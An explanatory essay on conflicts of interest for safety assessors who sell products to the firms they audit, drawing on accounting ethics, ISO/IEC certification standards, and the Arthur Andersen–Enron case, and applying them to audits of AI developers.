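# Conflicts of interest when safety assessors sell what they audit

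## How selling and judging come into conflict

In a safety assessment, one party judges another party's product or conduct, and outsiders rely on the result. A conflict of interest arises when the assessor stands to gain from a particular answer. American accountants were debating this problem by the early 1930s, and it has since appeared in other fields that rely on certification, including credit ratings, medical devices, aircraft and, recently, AI.

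A hypothetical firm sells software that monitors a company's AI systems and raises an alarm when they misbehave. An AI developer buys the software. A year later, the developer needs a certificate that its monitoring is adequate, and it asks the same firm to do the assessment. The firm knows the system better than any outsider could, but it also wants to keep selling the software, and a finding that the monitoring is inadequate would be partly a finding against its own product. Some real AI evaluators do sell tools to the developers they assess.

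### The parties, and what independence means

The firm is both a vendor, because it sells a product the developer relies on, and an assessor, because it judges whether something meets a standard. The developer is the audited party. A standards body may have defined "adequate" monitoring. The certificate exists for the benefit of other people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers. These people did not choose the assessor, and they seldom see its evidence, much of which is confidential.

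The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessment has advantages, because a company has access to its own material and internal methods are more mature than outside ones. The agency still thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. An outside assessor is worth paying only if it avoids that leniency. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that without independence, outside auditors would merely duplicate the work of a company's internal ones.

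Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the assessor reaches its conclusion without being swayed by outside influences. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt the assessor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, based a rule in 2000 on the view of such an outsider, an investor who knows all the relevant facts. An assessor can have one kind of independence without the other. The software firm might assess its customer honestly and still look compromised, while an assessor might be biased by a tie that nobody else knows about. Since nobody can inspect a state of mind, rules mostly restrict ties. This has a drawback, according to Moore and colleagues, who found that the American profession tended to respond to scandals with changes that improved the appearance of independence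 but did not improve independence in fact.

### Five threats

Accountancy has the most detailed vocabulary for these problems. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of conduct for accountants around the world, and its *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) sorts the dangers into five threats, all of which apply to the software firm.

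A self-interest threat exists because the firm could lose its software contract if it writes a damning report. A self-review threat exists because judging whether the developer's monitoring is adequate largely means judging whether the firm's own software works, and people are poor judges of their own past work. An advocacy threat would arise if the firm promoted the developer's position so far that its objectivity suffered, for example by lobbying for legislation on the developer's behalf. A familiarity threat exists because the engineers who installed the software have spent a year working alongside the developer's staff and like them. An intimidation threat comes from actual or perceived pressure, such as a hint that the developer might take its business elsewhere. The code includes a subtler example, in which an accountant feels pressed to agree with a client who knows more about the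 matter. This applies closely to AI developers, who often know more about their systems than an assessor does.

An accountant who finds a threat too serious must remove its cause, apply a safeguard such as review by someone outside the team, or turn the work down. An accountant who builds, installs or updates a client's IT controls and then gives an opinion on them might face a self-review threat and has to weigh it. If no safeguard is good enough, the accountant must give up either the service or the assessment. A firm that operates or monitors a client's IT systems has taken over part of management's job, and the code forbids it to assess those systems as well. So an accountant in the software firm's position might be able to argue for going ahead if the firm only licensed its product, but not if it also hosted the product and monitored the alarms.

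The code covers accountants and, in one part, practitioners who check companies' sustainability reporting. Certification bodies follow separate rules set by ISO, the international standards organisation. An AI assessor with no accountants on its staff may fall under neither the code nor the ISO rules.

### Three kinds of dependence

The threats arise because the assessor needs the audited party's fees, its purchases of other products, or its cooperation.

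Almost all assessors depend on fees from the organisations they assess. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein point out in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that auditors are hired and paid by the organisations they audit, and can be fired by them, rather than by the people they ostensibly represent. IESBA acknowledges in its code that any fee the client negotiates and pays creates a self-interest threat, which grows when one client supplies a large share of the firm's income or of a single partner's. The code also bans any assessment fee that depends on the outcome.

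An assessor can depend far more on selling a client other products than on audit fees. The work an audit takes roughly limits its fee, whereas a software contract can grow with the customer and renew every year. The code treats joint products and reselling arrangements between assessor and client as close business relationships, and allows them only if they are insignificant to both sides.

Assessors can depend on the party they audit for tools, data or access even when no money is involved. AI developers usually give assessors non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. An assessor that embarrasses a developer may be refused access next time, even if a charity or government paid for the whole assessment. Relying on a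 developer's tools creates the same problem. IESBA sees little harm in auditors buying from clients on ordinary commercial terms, including licensed technology, unless the purchase is unusually large or unusual in kind. That seems fair for office software, but it is less reassuring if an assessor uses the developer's own AI model to run its tests and has no substitute.

A standards body can fall into the same dependence even if it assesses no one. It needs money, technical experts and organisations willing to adopt its standards, and vendors can supply all three. Suppose the software firm lends two engineers to the committee that defines adequate monitoring, and the committee ends up requiring a feature that only the firm's product has. Every assessor who applies the standard, however honest, then steers customers towards the firm. Rules on assessor independence cannot prevent this, because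 the bias is in the requirement itself.

The SEC had legal authority over American accounting standards but, as Moore and colleagues recount, generally relied on the industry to set them. When the SEC drafted limits in June 2000 on what auditors could sell to audit clients, the large accounting firms lobbied hard and sharply raised their political donations. Members of Congress then pressed the SEC, which settled for a rule that companies disclose what they paid their auditors. IESBA's arrangements partly address this kind of industry influence. A separate foundation now supports the board and a public-interest body oversees it, but the profession's global federation still publishes the code and owns the copyright.

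### DeAngelo's argument

How far an assessor gives in to a client should depend on what the assessor would lose if this were discovered. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo built a theory on that trade-off in two 1981 papers, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) restates it step by step.

DeAngelo assumed that the first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor is still learning about the client. Auditors competing for the client foresee the later savings, so they bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the loss through later fees that exceed their costs. The winner loses this investment if the client leaves unexpectedly, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

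But the auditor has similar investments in all its other clients. If it covers up for one client and is found out, the others may leave too, because the signature of an auditor known to cover up is of no use to them. Their future business works as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits by cheating. A large firm with many clients has more to forfeit than a small one, so DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, expected large firms to be more independent. The paper defined audit quality as the chance, as the market estimates it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, later treated spreading income across clients as the key ingredient in private incentives for good auditing.

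A stripped-down version of the argument fits on one line. Let G be the future profit that the assessor gives up by reporting a fault, p the probability that its silence would later come to light, and D the profit it would lose in that case. An assessor that cares only about money stays silent when

G > p × D

The following numbers are invented. An assessor charges an AI developer $200,000 a year for an audit that costs $150,000 to carry out, and expects to keep the client for five years. Reporting a serious fault would end the relationship, so G, the profit the assessor keeps by staying silent, is five times $50,000, or $250,000. The assessor has 40 other clients on the same terms, worth $10 million in profit over the five years. Half of them would leave after a scandal, so D, the profit lost, is $5 million. If the chance of exposure, p, is one in ten, the expected loss from silence, p ×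 D, is $500,000. This is twice G, so even an assessor that cares only about profit would report the fault unless the chance of exposure fell below 5 per cent.

Suppose the same assessor also sells the developer monitoring software for $800,000 a year, four times the audit fee, and $400,000 of that is profit. A bad report would end both contracts. The gain from silence, G, rises to $2.25 million, while the expected loss from exposure, p × D, stays at $500,000. The chance of exposure would have to reach 45 per cent before honesty cost the assessor less than silence.

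A firm with software customers also has more to lose from a scandal. If it has ten other customers for the same software, each worth $2 million over five years, and half of them leave too, D would be $15 million and p × D would be $1.5 million, still less than the $2.25 million for G. Nine of the ten would have to leave before p × D exceeded G. A scandal about the software itself might conceivably drive that many away, but an honest report about the software would alarm those ten customers too, making G far larger than $2.25 million. A developer that decides what its assessor may see and publish can also lower p, and therefore p × D.

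### What the inequality leaves out

Simunic and Stein had doubts about the theory, noting that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach was vague. Early tests were largely inconclusive. In one that they describe, Nichols and Smith looked at 51 listed companies that switched between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones from 1973 to 1979. Share prices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the differences were not statistically significant.

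The vagueness about discovery matters because the software firm's best defence is that it would discover more faults. Many people inside and outside accountancy have argued that an auditor with deep consulting ties is better equipped to handle a client's complicated affairs. We can weigh this claim using DeAngelo's definition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessor unfamiliar with the system finds 60 of every 100 serious faults and reports 90% of them, or 54. A vendor who knows the system finds 80, so it reports more faults than the unfamiliar assessor only if it reports more than about two-thirds of what it finds.

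The inequality also models the firm as one decision-maker. A partner whose career depends on a single client has a personal G, while much of D would fall on colleagues. Lawmakers also cannot simply raise D through the courts. In the theoretical model of *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (2016), if the law imposes damages for falling below a minimum standard, an auditor who would have been careful for the sake of reputation alone may choose to fall below the standard and do worse work than before.

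The largest omission is unconscious bias. G, p and D describe an assessor that has seen the fault and is deciding whether to mention it. But Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that most bad audits happen because people who want a certain conclusion dismiss the evidence against it and go easy on the evidence for it, without noticing. Moore and colleagues call the slow version "moral seduction": pressures build up gradually, and most professionals sincerely believe that each of their decisions was justified. An engineer at the software firm could see that the program missed an alarm, think of a reason why the test was unfair, and file the miss as minor without ever deciding to hide it.

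If that is how it happens, raising p or D does little, because people do not fear exposure for a fault they don't believe they have. An assessor's sincere assurance that it feels no pressure is also poor evidence. IESBA's code acknowledges unconscious bias and suggests expert advice, consultation with colleagues and training. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore also wanted training but thought it far from sufficient. In Martin's summary, their first remedy is for audit firms to give up consulting and tax work altogether. They also propose fixed-term contracts that prevent the client from dismissing the auditor during the term or rehiring the firm afterwards. Such measures reduce G, so they can work even when the auditor is unaware of a problem. They also cost money and sacrifice expertise, and Moore and colleagues accept that trying to eliminate conflicts of interest entirely would be prohibitively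 expensive.

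## The international rules that separate certifying from selling

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish rules for certifiers, inspectors and the bodies that check them. Firms follow these rules when they certify farm produce, information security and, more recently, how companies manage AI. SOC 2, the American examination of a service company's controls, follows accountants' rules instead.

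### A chain of checks

Suppose an AI developer wants a certificate for its AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which it controls the AI it builds or uses. A committee wrote the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard. The developer hires a certification body, which audits it against that standard and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certification body by reading its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also review one another.

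Each kind of checker has its own rulebook. ISO (2015) sets the rules for certifiers of management systems in a document numbered 17021-1. Certifiers of products, processes and services follow 17065. Inspectors, who examine particular items and may supply evidence to certifiers, follow 17020. Accreditation bodies follow 17011, in which ISO (2017) defines accreditation as a third party's formal demonstration that an assessor is competent for specific tasks. Accreditation is a judgement on the assessor, and a certifier may not use it to imply that the accreditation body has approved a product. (EU governments separately designate notified bodies to check certain products before sale.)

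Accreditation bodies also use 17011 when they review each other. Two international associations oversaw these reviews until the end of 2025. A single society registered in New Zealand then took over, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). The society aims to let a certificate accredited in one country count in others.

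### What a certifier may not sell

The US Department of Agriculture's checklist for certifiers (USDA, 2019) reproduces 17065 clause by clause. Under the central rule, clause 4.2.6, a certifier may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product that it certifies. It may not design, implement or maintain a process or service that it certifies, operate such a process, or provide such a service. It may not offer its clients consultancy. Where certification includes a check of the client's management system, the certifier may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits.

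"Consultancy" has a narrower meaning in 17065 than in ordinary speech. According to Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), it means taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product being certified, or in the equivalent work on a process or service. Selling the client something unrelated does not count. The imaginary firm that sells monitoring software to an AI developer could not certify that software, and probably could not certify an AI system with the software built in. But clause 4.2.6 would not stop it from certifying the developer's other products, although the software contract would give it the same reason to please the client. The firm would only have to treat the contract as a risk to its impartiality and show how it eliminates or minimises that risk.

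The ban covers the certifier, the rest of its legal entity and any entity under its "organizational control". Under clause 7.6.4, the certifier has such control over another company if it owns a majority of it, holds a majority of its board seats, or has documented authority over it within the same group. Because only control by the certifier counts, its subsidiary may not make the certified product, but the certifier's parent company may, and so may a sister company that the certifier does not control.

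Looser rules apply to a certifier's parent and sister companies. Clause 4.2.7 requires the certifier to ensure that their activities do not compromise its impartiality. If one of these companies offers the product or advises on it, the same owner can still profit from both businesses, but clause 4.2.8 restricts what their staff may do. The certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers may not take part in the other company's business, and the other company's staff may not manage the certifier or take part in its reviews or decisions.

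Accreditation bodies interpret these boundaries differently. The standard 17021-1 has a similar ban on management-system consultancy, and *Question 47.1* (2024), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, confirms that the ban covers every form of organizational control. It also allows a certifier to share part of its name with a consultancy outside its control, and does not count this as marketing the two together. Standards Malaysia is stricter in principle. Its policy bars any "related body" from consultancy connected with the certification, and a common name or an informal understanding can make a body related. But an annex to the policy puts no specific restriction on what a related body may sell, as long as the certifier stays objective.

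The clause numbers for 17065 come from its 2012 edition. DIN (2026), the German standards body, invited comments on the final draft of a new edition until 28 October 2026. DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards* describes the amendments as limited.

### The two-year wait

Under 17021-1, a certifier may never sell management-system consultancy, but a waiting period can resolve some related conflicts. If a company with ties to the certifier has advised a client on its management system, clause 5.2.7 classes this as a significant threat to impartiality. The "recognized mitigation" is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying that system. The same minimum applies when the certifier has carried out internal audits for a client, and before an individual who has advised a client can audit it. Under 17065, the certifier or the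 certification scheme sets the waiting period for individuals, and two years is common, according to a note in the standard.

These rules are harder to apply to freelancers. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* concerns several certifiers whose contracted auditors mostly sell consultancy as well. In another query to European Accreditation, the questioner notes that many auditors contract with certifiers through their own one-person consultancies. The questioner reads the rules as treating such an auditor as a company with ties to the certifier, so the certifier would have to wait two years before certifying a client the auditor had advised. If the auditor were contracted as an individual, the certifier could send someone else. The questioner had recently come across one auditor doing a certifier's annual check while another auditor from the same certifier was selling consultancy,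 apparently to the same company. Neither query shows that an audit was lenient or how common the problem is. But where the same freelancers do both jobs, the separation depends heavily on how the certifier assigns them.

### Grading inspectors by their distance from the maker

ISO/IEC 17020 takes another approach, allowing inspectors who are close to the maker but putting them in a different class. The 2012 edition had three classes. A type A body was an independent third party. A type B body was a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that designed, made, supplied or used the kind of thing inspected, and it worked for that organisation, as an oil company's own pressure-vessel inspectors do. A type C body was also part of such an organisation but did not have to be a separate part, so a lift manufacturer's service department might qualify.

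A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 appeared on 27 March 2026, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. It keeps type A and puts all other inspection bodies into "type non-A", which ISO (2026) says reduces ambiguity. The Irish accreditation body, INAB, gives inspection bodies until March 2029 to switch.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, sets out the new requirements. A type A inspector may not design, manufacture, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects "or similar competitive items". A type A inspector with a stake in one lift manufacturer therefore may not inspect a rival's lifts either. Common ownership with a manufacturer also disqualifies the inspector, unless the owners cannot influence the outcome. This rule covers parent and sister companies, which the ban in ISO/IEC 17065 does not.

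An inspection body that is not type A must separate inspection from its other activities, and the same person may not both make and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it. NATA pairs these requirements with the old requirements for type C.

European Accreditation's *Question 32.7 Other standards* (2016) says that the owner of a certification scheme decides whether inspections within a certification must meet the type A rules. Inspectors of any type can therefore supply the evidence for an independent certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 even lets a certifier rely on tests from the client's own laboratory, if the certifier manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. This permission could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often have the best access and equipment for testing their models.

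### Outsiders and second opinions

ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality", often a committee, to advise the certifier on its policies and on any tendency to let commercial considerations interfere with its impartiality. Its members may include clients, manufacturers, regulators and consumer groups. No single interest may predominate, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. The committee must have access to all the information it needs. If top management ignores its advice, the committee may act independently, for instance by informing the accreditation body or the authorities, but it must respect confidentiality.

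The committee has some force because it can go over management's head. But the certifier identifies and invites the interested parties. USDA's list of candidates includes clients, manufacturers and trade associations, which may have similar reasons to prefer an easy certificate. The 2015 edition of 17021-1 is less demanding, requiring certifiers to consult a balanced range of interested parties as part of their risk assessment.

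ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to separate evaluation from decision. One person or team tests or inspects the product. Whoever reviews the results and whoever makes the certification decision must have taken no part in that work, although one person may do both. This guards against an evaluator who has grown friendly with the client or attached to an early conclusion. It does little about a conflict that affects the whole firm, because the evaluator and the decision-maker both work for a business that wants to keep the client.

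### What the AI standard adds

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) covers certifiers that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. All the impartiality rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 still apply to these certifiers, and clause 5.2.2.1 of ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the kinds of advice they may not sell to the clients they certify. The ban covers consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection and risk management, and serving as a client's external data protection officer.

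A certifier may still teach public courses if it sticks to generic information, and it may visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. It may not use this preliminary work to justify a shorter audit. During the audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions for the management system or the AI itself. It also may not evade the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments.

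These clauses mainly cover advice and do not mention a certifier that licenses software to its client. 17021-1 defines consultancy as participation in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system. Installing and configuring a monitoring tool seems to fit that definition, but selling an off-the-shelf licence fits it less well. The ban on recommending specific AI products might cover such a sale, since selling a tool almost always involves recommending it.

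ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without the material, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. This gives the certifier firm grounds for refusing to work without the evidence it needs, although it may lose the fee. The certifier may not outsource the work. Its auditors need at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. People with that background will often have worked for AI companies or advised them, so the two-year wait may rule out some of the best-qualified auditors.

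### A cloud company applies

A company that rents out computing power and sells its own AI models might want to certify the AI systems its customers run on its cloud.

Clause 4.2.6(a) of ISO/IEC 17065 bars a certification department inside the company from certifying the company's own models, because the company designed them. Whether the department may certify customers' systems can depend on what the certificate covers. If it covers a system as a running service, including hosting, 4.2.6(c) should bar certification, because the company helps to provide and maintain that service. If it covers only the customer's software, the company did not make the product. The company might still be a distributor, if it sells the software through its online marketplace, or a consultant, if its engineers helped to install it. If the company is neither, 4.2.6 does not apply, and the company need only show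 that it has dealt with the risk from its hosting fees.

Next, the company moves the department into a subsidiary. Clause 4.2.6 no longer covers the parent's cloud business, because the subsidiary does not control its parent. The clause would apply if the certifier owned the cloud business instead. Under 4.2.7, the subsidiary must still ensure that the cloud business does not compromise its work. Under 4.2.8, the two must keep their staff separate if the parent offers the product or advises on it. An accreditation body might decide that the subsidiary cannot meet 4.2.7, but no clause rules out the arrangement in advance.

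Under the inspection standard, 17020, the subsidiary cannot be a type A inspector of systems that its parent supplies or maintains. Clause A.1(d) of the 2026 edition excludes common ownership unless the owner cannot influence the outcome, and a parent holding all the shares could hardly show that. Because the parent sells AI models, the words "similar competitive items" would probably also bar the subsidiary from type A inspection of rival models hosted elsewhere. The subsidiary could still apply as a non-A inspector, and a certification scheme could choose to accept its reports.

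The company's last option is to certify its customers' AI management systems. Renting out servers is not consultancy, but if the company also advises those customers on managing security or data protection, clause 5.2.2.1 of 42006 bars it from certifying them. If it sells them only computing power, the main obstacle is clause 5.2.3 of 17021-1, which forbids certification when a relationship poses an unacceptable threat to impartiality. ISO's example is a wholly owned subsidiary seeking a certificate from its parent. A customer that spends millions on hosting is a less obvious case, and the certifier's own top management first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

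### Who pays, and for what

ISO acknowledges in 17021-1 that a certifier's revenue from its clients is a potential threat to its impartiality, but it does so in the document's principles, which are not themselves auditable requirements. The rules restrict what else a certifier may sell, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so a client that finds one too strict can try another.

Certifiers pay fees to their accreditation bodies, as 17011 requires. The pressure to be lenient is probably weaker here, because accreditation bodies normally do not distribute profits and most get their authority from government. Each EU member state has only one accreditation body, according to European Accreditation, so a certifier that dislikes its accreditation body has few alternatives, and the body risks little income by being strict. That protection would be weaker in a country where several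 accreditation bodies compete. The standard also forbids accreditation bodies from offering the testing, inspection or certification that they accredit. But accreditation bodies are reviewed by peers who will face review themselves, which may give them a reason to go easy on one another.

The chain also places no limits on certifiers that stay outside it. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presents 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest, because it publishes 42001 and 42006 in Britain and certifies companies, including KPMG Australia, to 42001.

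Even an impartial certifier can vouch only for what it has examined. A developer could have thorough procedures for assessing risk and still release a model that gives dangerous advice. Management-system audits also rely on samples, and ISO cautions that they do not guarantee full conformity. Under 42006, the certificate must carry a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services. But ISO allows a product certifier working under 17065 to use a 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests. The product certifier takes responsibility for any earlier results it uses, though an error in the first audit could still carry over into the second certificate.

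Certifying an AI product properly would mean testing the whole system in the setting where people use it, and methods for this are immature. Davis, Martin and Moon cite a finding in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. About two-thirds of these proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

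## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the ban on selling advice to audit clients

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited it for 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Shareholders could look up both figures because of the disclosure rule the SEC had accepted as a compromise that year. The $27 million covered tax work and some jobs closely tied to the audit, as well as consulting.

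### What Andersen sold to Enron

Most large companies have internal auditors, who check the company's controls for its management and directors. In the mid-1990s, Enron handed this work to Andersen under a five-year, $18 million contract, and about 40 of Enron's internal auditors went to work for Andersen. Andersen's external auditors then had to decide how far to rely on controls that their own colleagues had checked.

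Andersen also advised on the structures that brought Enron down. Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by using partnerships, some of them run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. The accounting rules of the time could allow this if outside investors supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose it. Andersen helped Enron apply these rules and then audited the results. In February 2002, an inquiry for Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. An Andersen auditor who rejected the accounting would have been rejecting advice that Andersen had sold to Enron.

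That is a self-review threat, and Andersen also faced a self-interest threat. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. Fox News (2015) reports that they talked about Fastow's conflicts of interest and estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, nearly double what it had paid in 2000. They decided they could manage the risks.

Andersen had an internal safeguard, a group of technical experts who advised on hard accounting questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's transactions. The partners on the Enron audit overrode some of his advice, and in March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron matters. This kind of internal review does little to protect an audit if the client can get the reviewer removed.

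On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. In November, Enron restated its accounts back to 1997, reducing reported profit by $586 million. According to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001), Andersen told Congress that it had made "honest errors", including a professional judgement about one partnership that turned out to be wrong. On a larger partnership, Chewco, Andersen blamed Enron for hiding a side agreement that left the outside investment short of 3%.

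Nobody can rerun the audits without the non-audit fees, so the records cannot prove that those fees caused the errors. But Andersen's defence does not rule out a conflict of interest either. If Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore are right about unconscious bias, a compromised auditor will usually believe that their errors were honest mistakes.

The case also fits poorly with DeAngelo's theory that large firms protect their reputations. In Andersen's last full year, Enron supplied roughly 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. Under the theory, Andersen should have given up Enron rather than risk the rest of its revenue. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, than to Andersen's partners elsewhere, who also lost their firm.

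### The conviction and its reversal

Andersen collapsed over its handling of documents. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* recounts that, when the firm knew an SEC investigation was imminent, managers told staff to follow its document retention policy, which required them to destroy many papers. The government charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients were already leaving, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August.

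In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen's people honestly believed they were acting lawfully. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required". Legal experts told The New York Times that the ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. The ruling also did not address the quality of the audits, which the charge had not covered. Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the decision came too late to revive the firm. Only four firms of that size remained, which has made regulators warier of rules or penalties that would prevent large companies from hiring another of them.

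### How the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a listed company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal audit
- management functions and human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
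- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The new oversight board can add to the list of banned services. The SEC's rules divide the same services into ten categories, and firms with existing contracts had until May 2004 to finish the work, according to FindLaw. Most of the list follows from three principles: an auditor should not check its own work, act as the client's management or argue the client's case.

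This law would have barred Andersen from running Enron's internal audit. The ban on information systems covers hardware or software that gathers the data behind the financial statements or produces significant information for them. The SEC allows an exception if the auditor can reasonably conclude that it will not have to audit the results. A tool that monitors an AI system would usually fall outside this ban because it does not supply data for the financial statements. An equivalent rule for AI assessors would have to cover tools that produce the evidence they examine.

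The ban applies only to services for audit clients. A firm may still sell consulting to any other company, and may sell its audit clients tax advice and other services that are not on the list. Under section 202 of the Act, the client's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, must approve these services in advance. Minor services that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the outset are exempt from this requirement.

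The Act also makes the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. This is meant to stop a chief financial officer from dismissing an auditor who questions the figures, but it works only if the committee is willing to challenge management. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school.

Section 203 addresses familiarity between auditors and clients by requiring the lead partner on an audit to hand over after five years, down from the earlier limit of seven (EY, 2017). The reviewing partner must also rotate. The firm itself may stay indefinitely, so a new partner takes over a client that the firm still wants to keep.

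Section 206 requires a cooling-off period: a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm during the year before the current audit began. Without this rule, auditors might go easy on a future employer or find it hard to challenge a former boss. But a year is short, and the rule would not have covered one of Enron's most important links with Andersen, because Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had left Andersen for Enron in 1991.

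The Act's largest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before 2002, big accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review shortly after Enron collapsed. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The SEC appoints the board's five members, and only two of them may be current or former certified accountants. Most of the board's money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and securities dealers, so an audit firm cannot cut that funding by objecting to an inspection.

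### Caps and separate audit arms in Europe

The European Union adopted similar bans in a 2014 regulation and added a cap on fees. A firm that audits a listed company, bank or insurer may charge that client for other permitted services only up to 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. The cap excludes work that the law requires. If Enron's audit fee had averaged $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well under the $27 million Enron paid for other services.

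A list of banned services mainly addresses the risk that auditors will review their own work, whereas a cap limits their income from services that seem harmless individually. But a cap set as a ratio of the audit fee rises with that fee, and it lets an auditor earn more from a large company than from a small one.

The EU rules also stop a firm from auditing a company if it designed the company's financial information systems in the year before the period under audit. Companies must normally change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow 20 if the company puts the work out to tender. Changing firms comes closer than partner rotation to the fixed terms that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted, because the firm knows it will eventually lose the client whatever it reports.

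Britain has also tried to change incentives inside the firms. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to run their audit arms separately by June 2024. Each audit arm has a board with a majority of independent members and publishes its own profits. Audit partners should not persistently share more profit than the audit arm earns, and selling other services should not raise their pay.

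In DeAngelo's terms, the British arrangement reduces what an individual partner gains by protecting a consulting contract, but the firm still owns and profits from both businesses. EY planned to split its worldwide audit and consulting businesses completely, partly because independence rules kept its consultants from selling to audit clients. It abandoned the plan in 2023 after its partners could not agree on the terms.

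### Do other fees make audits worse?

The disclosure rule of 2000 gave researchers their first broad American data on what auditors earned from services other than auditing. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson used these data in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). They gathered fee figures from about 3,000 proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, and looked for signs that managers had adjusted the companies' reported profits.

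One sign of possible manipulation was the size of "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet appeared as cash, such as sales on credit or estimates of bad debts. Researchers use a statistical model to predict their normal size and treat the remainder as possible manipulation. The other sign was a profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Companies where other services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees had larger discretionary accruals and more often just met or narrowly beat forecasts.

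Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew questioned the method in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). Accruals also vary with a business's performance, so they adjusted for it and then separated accruals that raised profits from those that lowered them. Only the accruals that lowered profits were still associated with a higher share of other fees. Auditor leniency does not easily explain this result, since most managers under pressure want to report more profit. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts.

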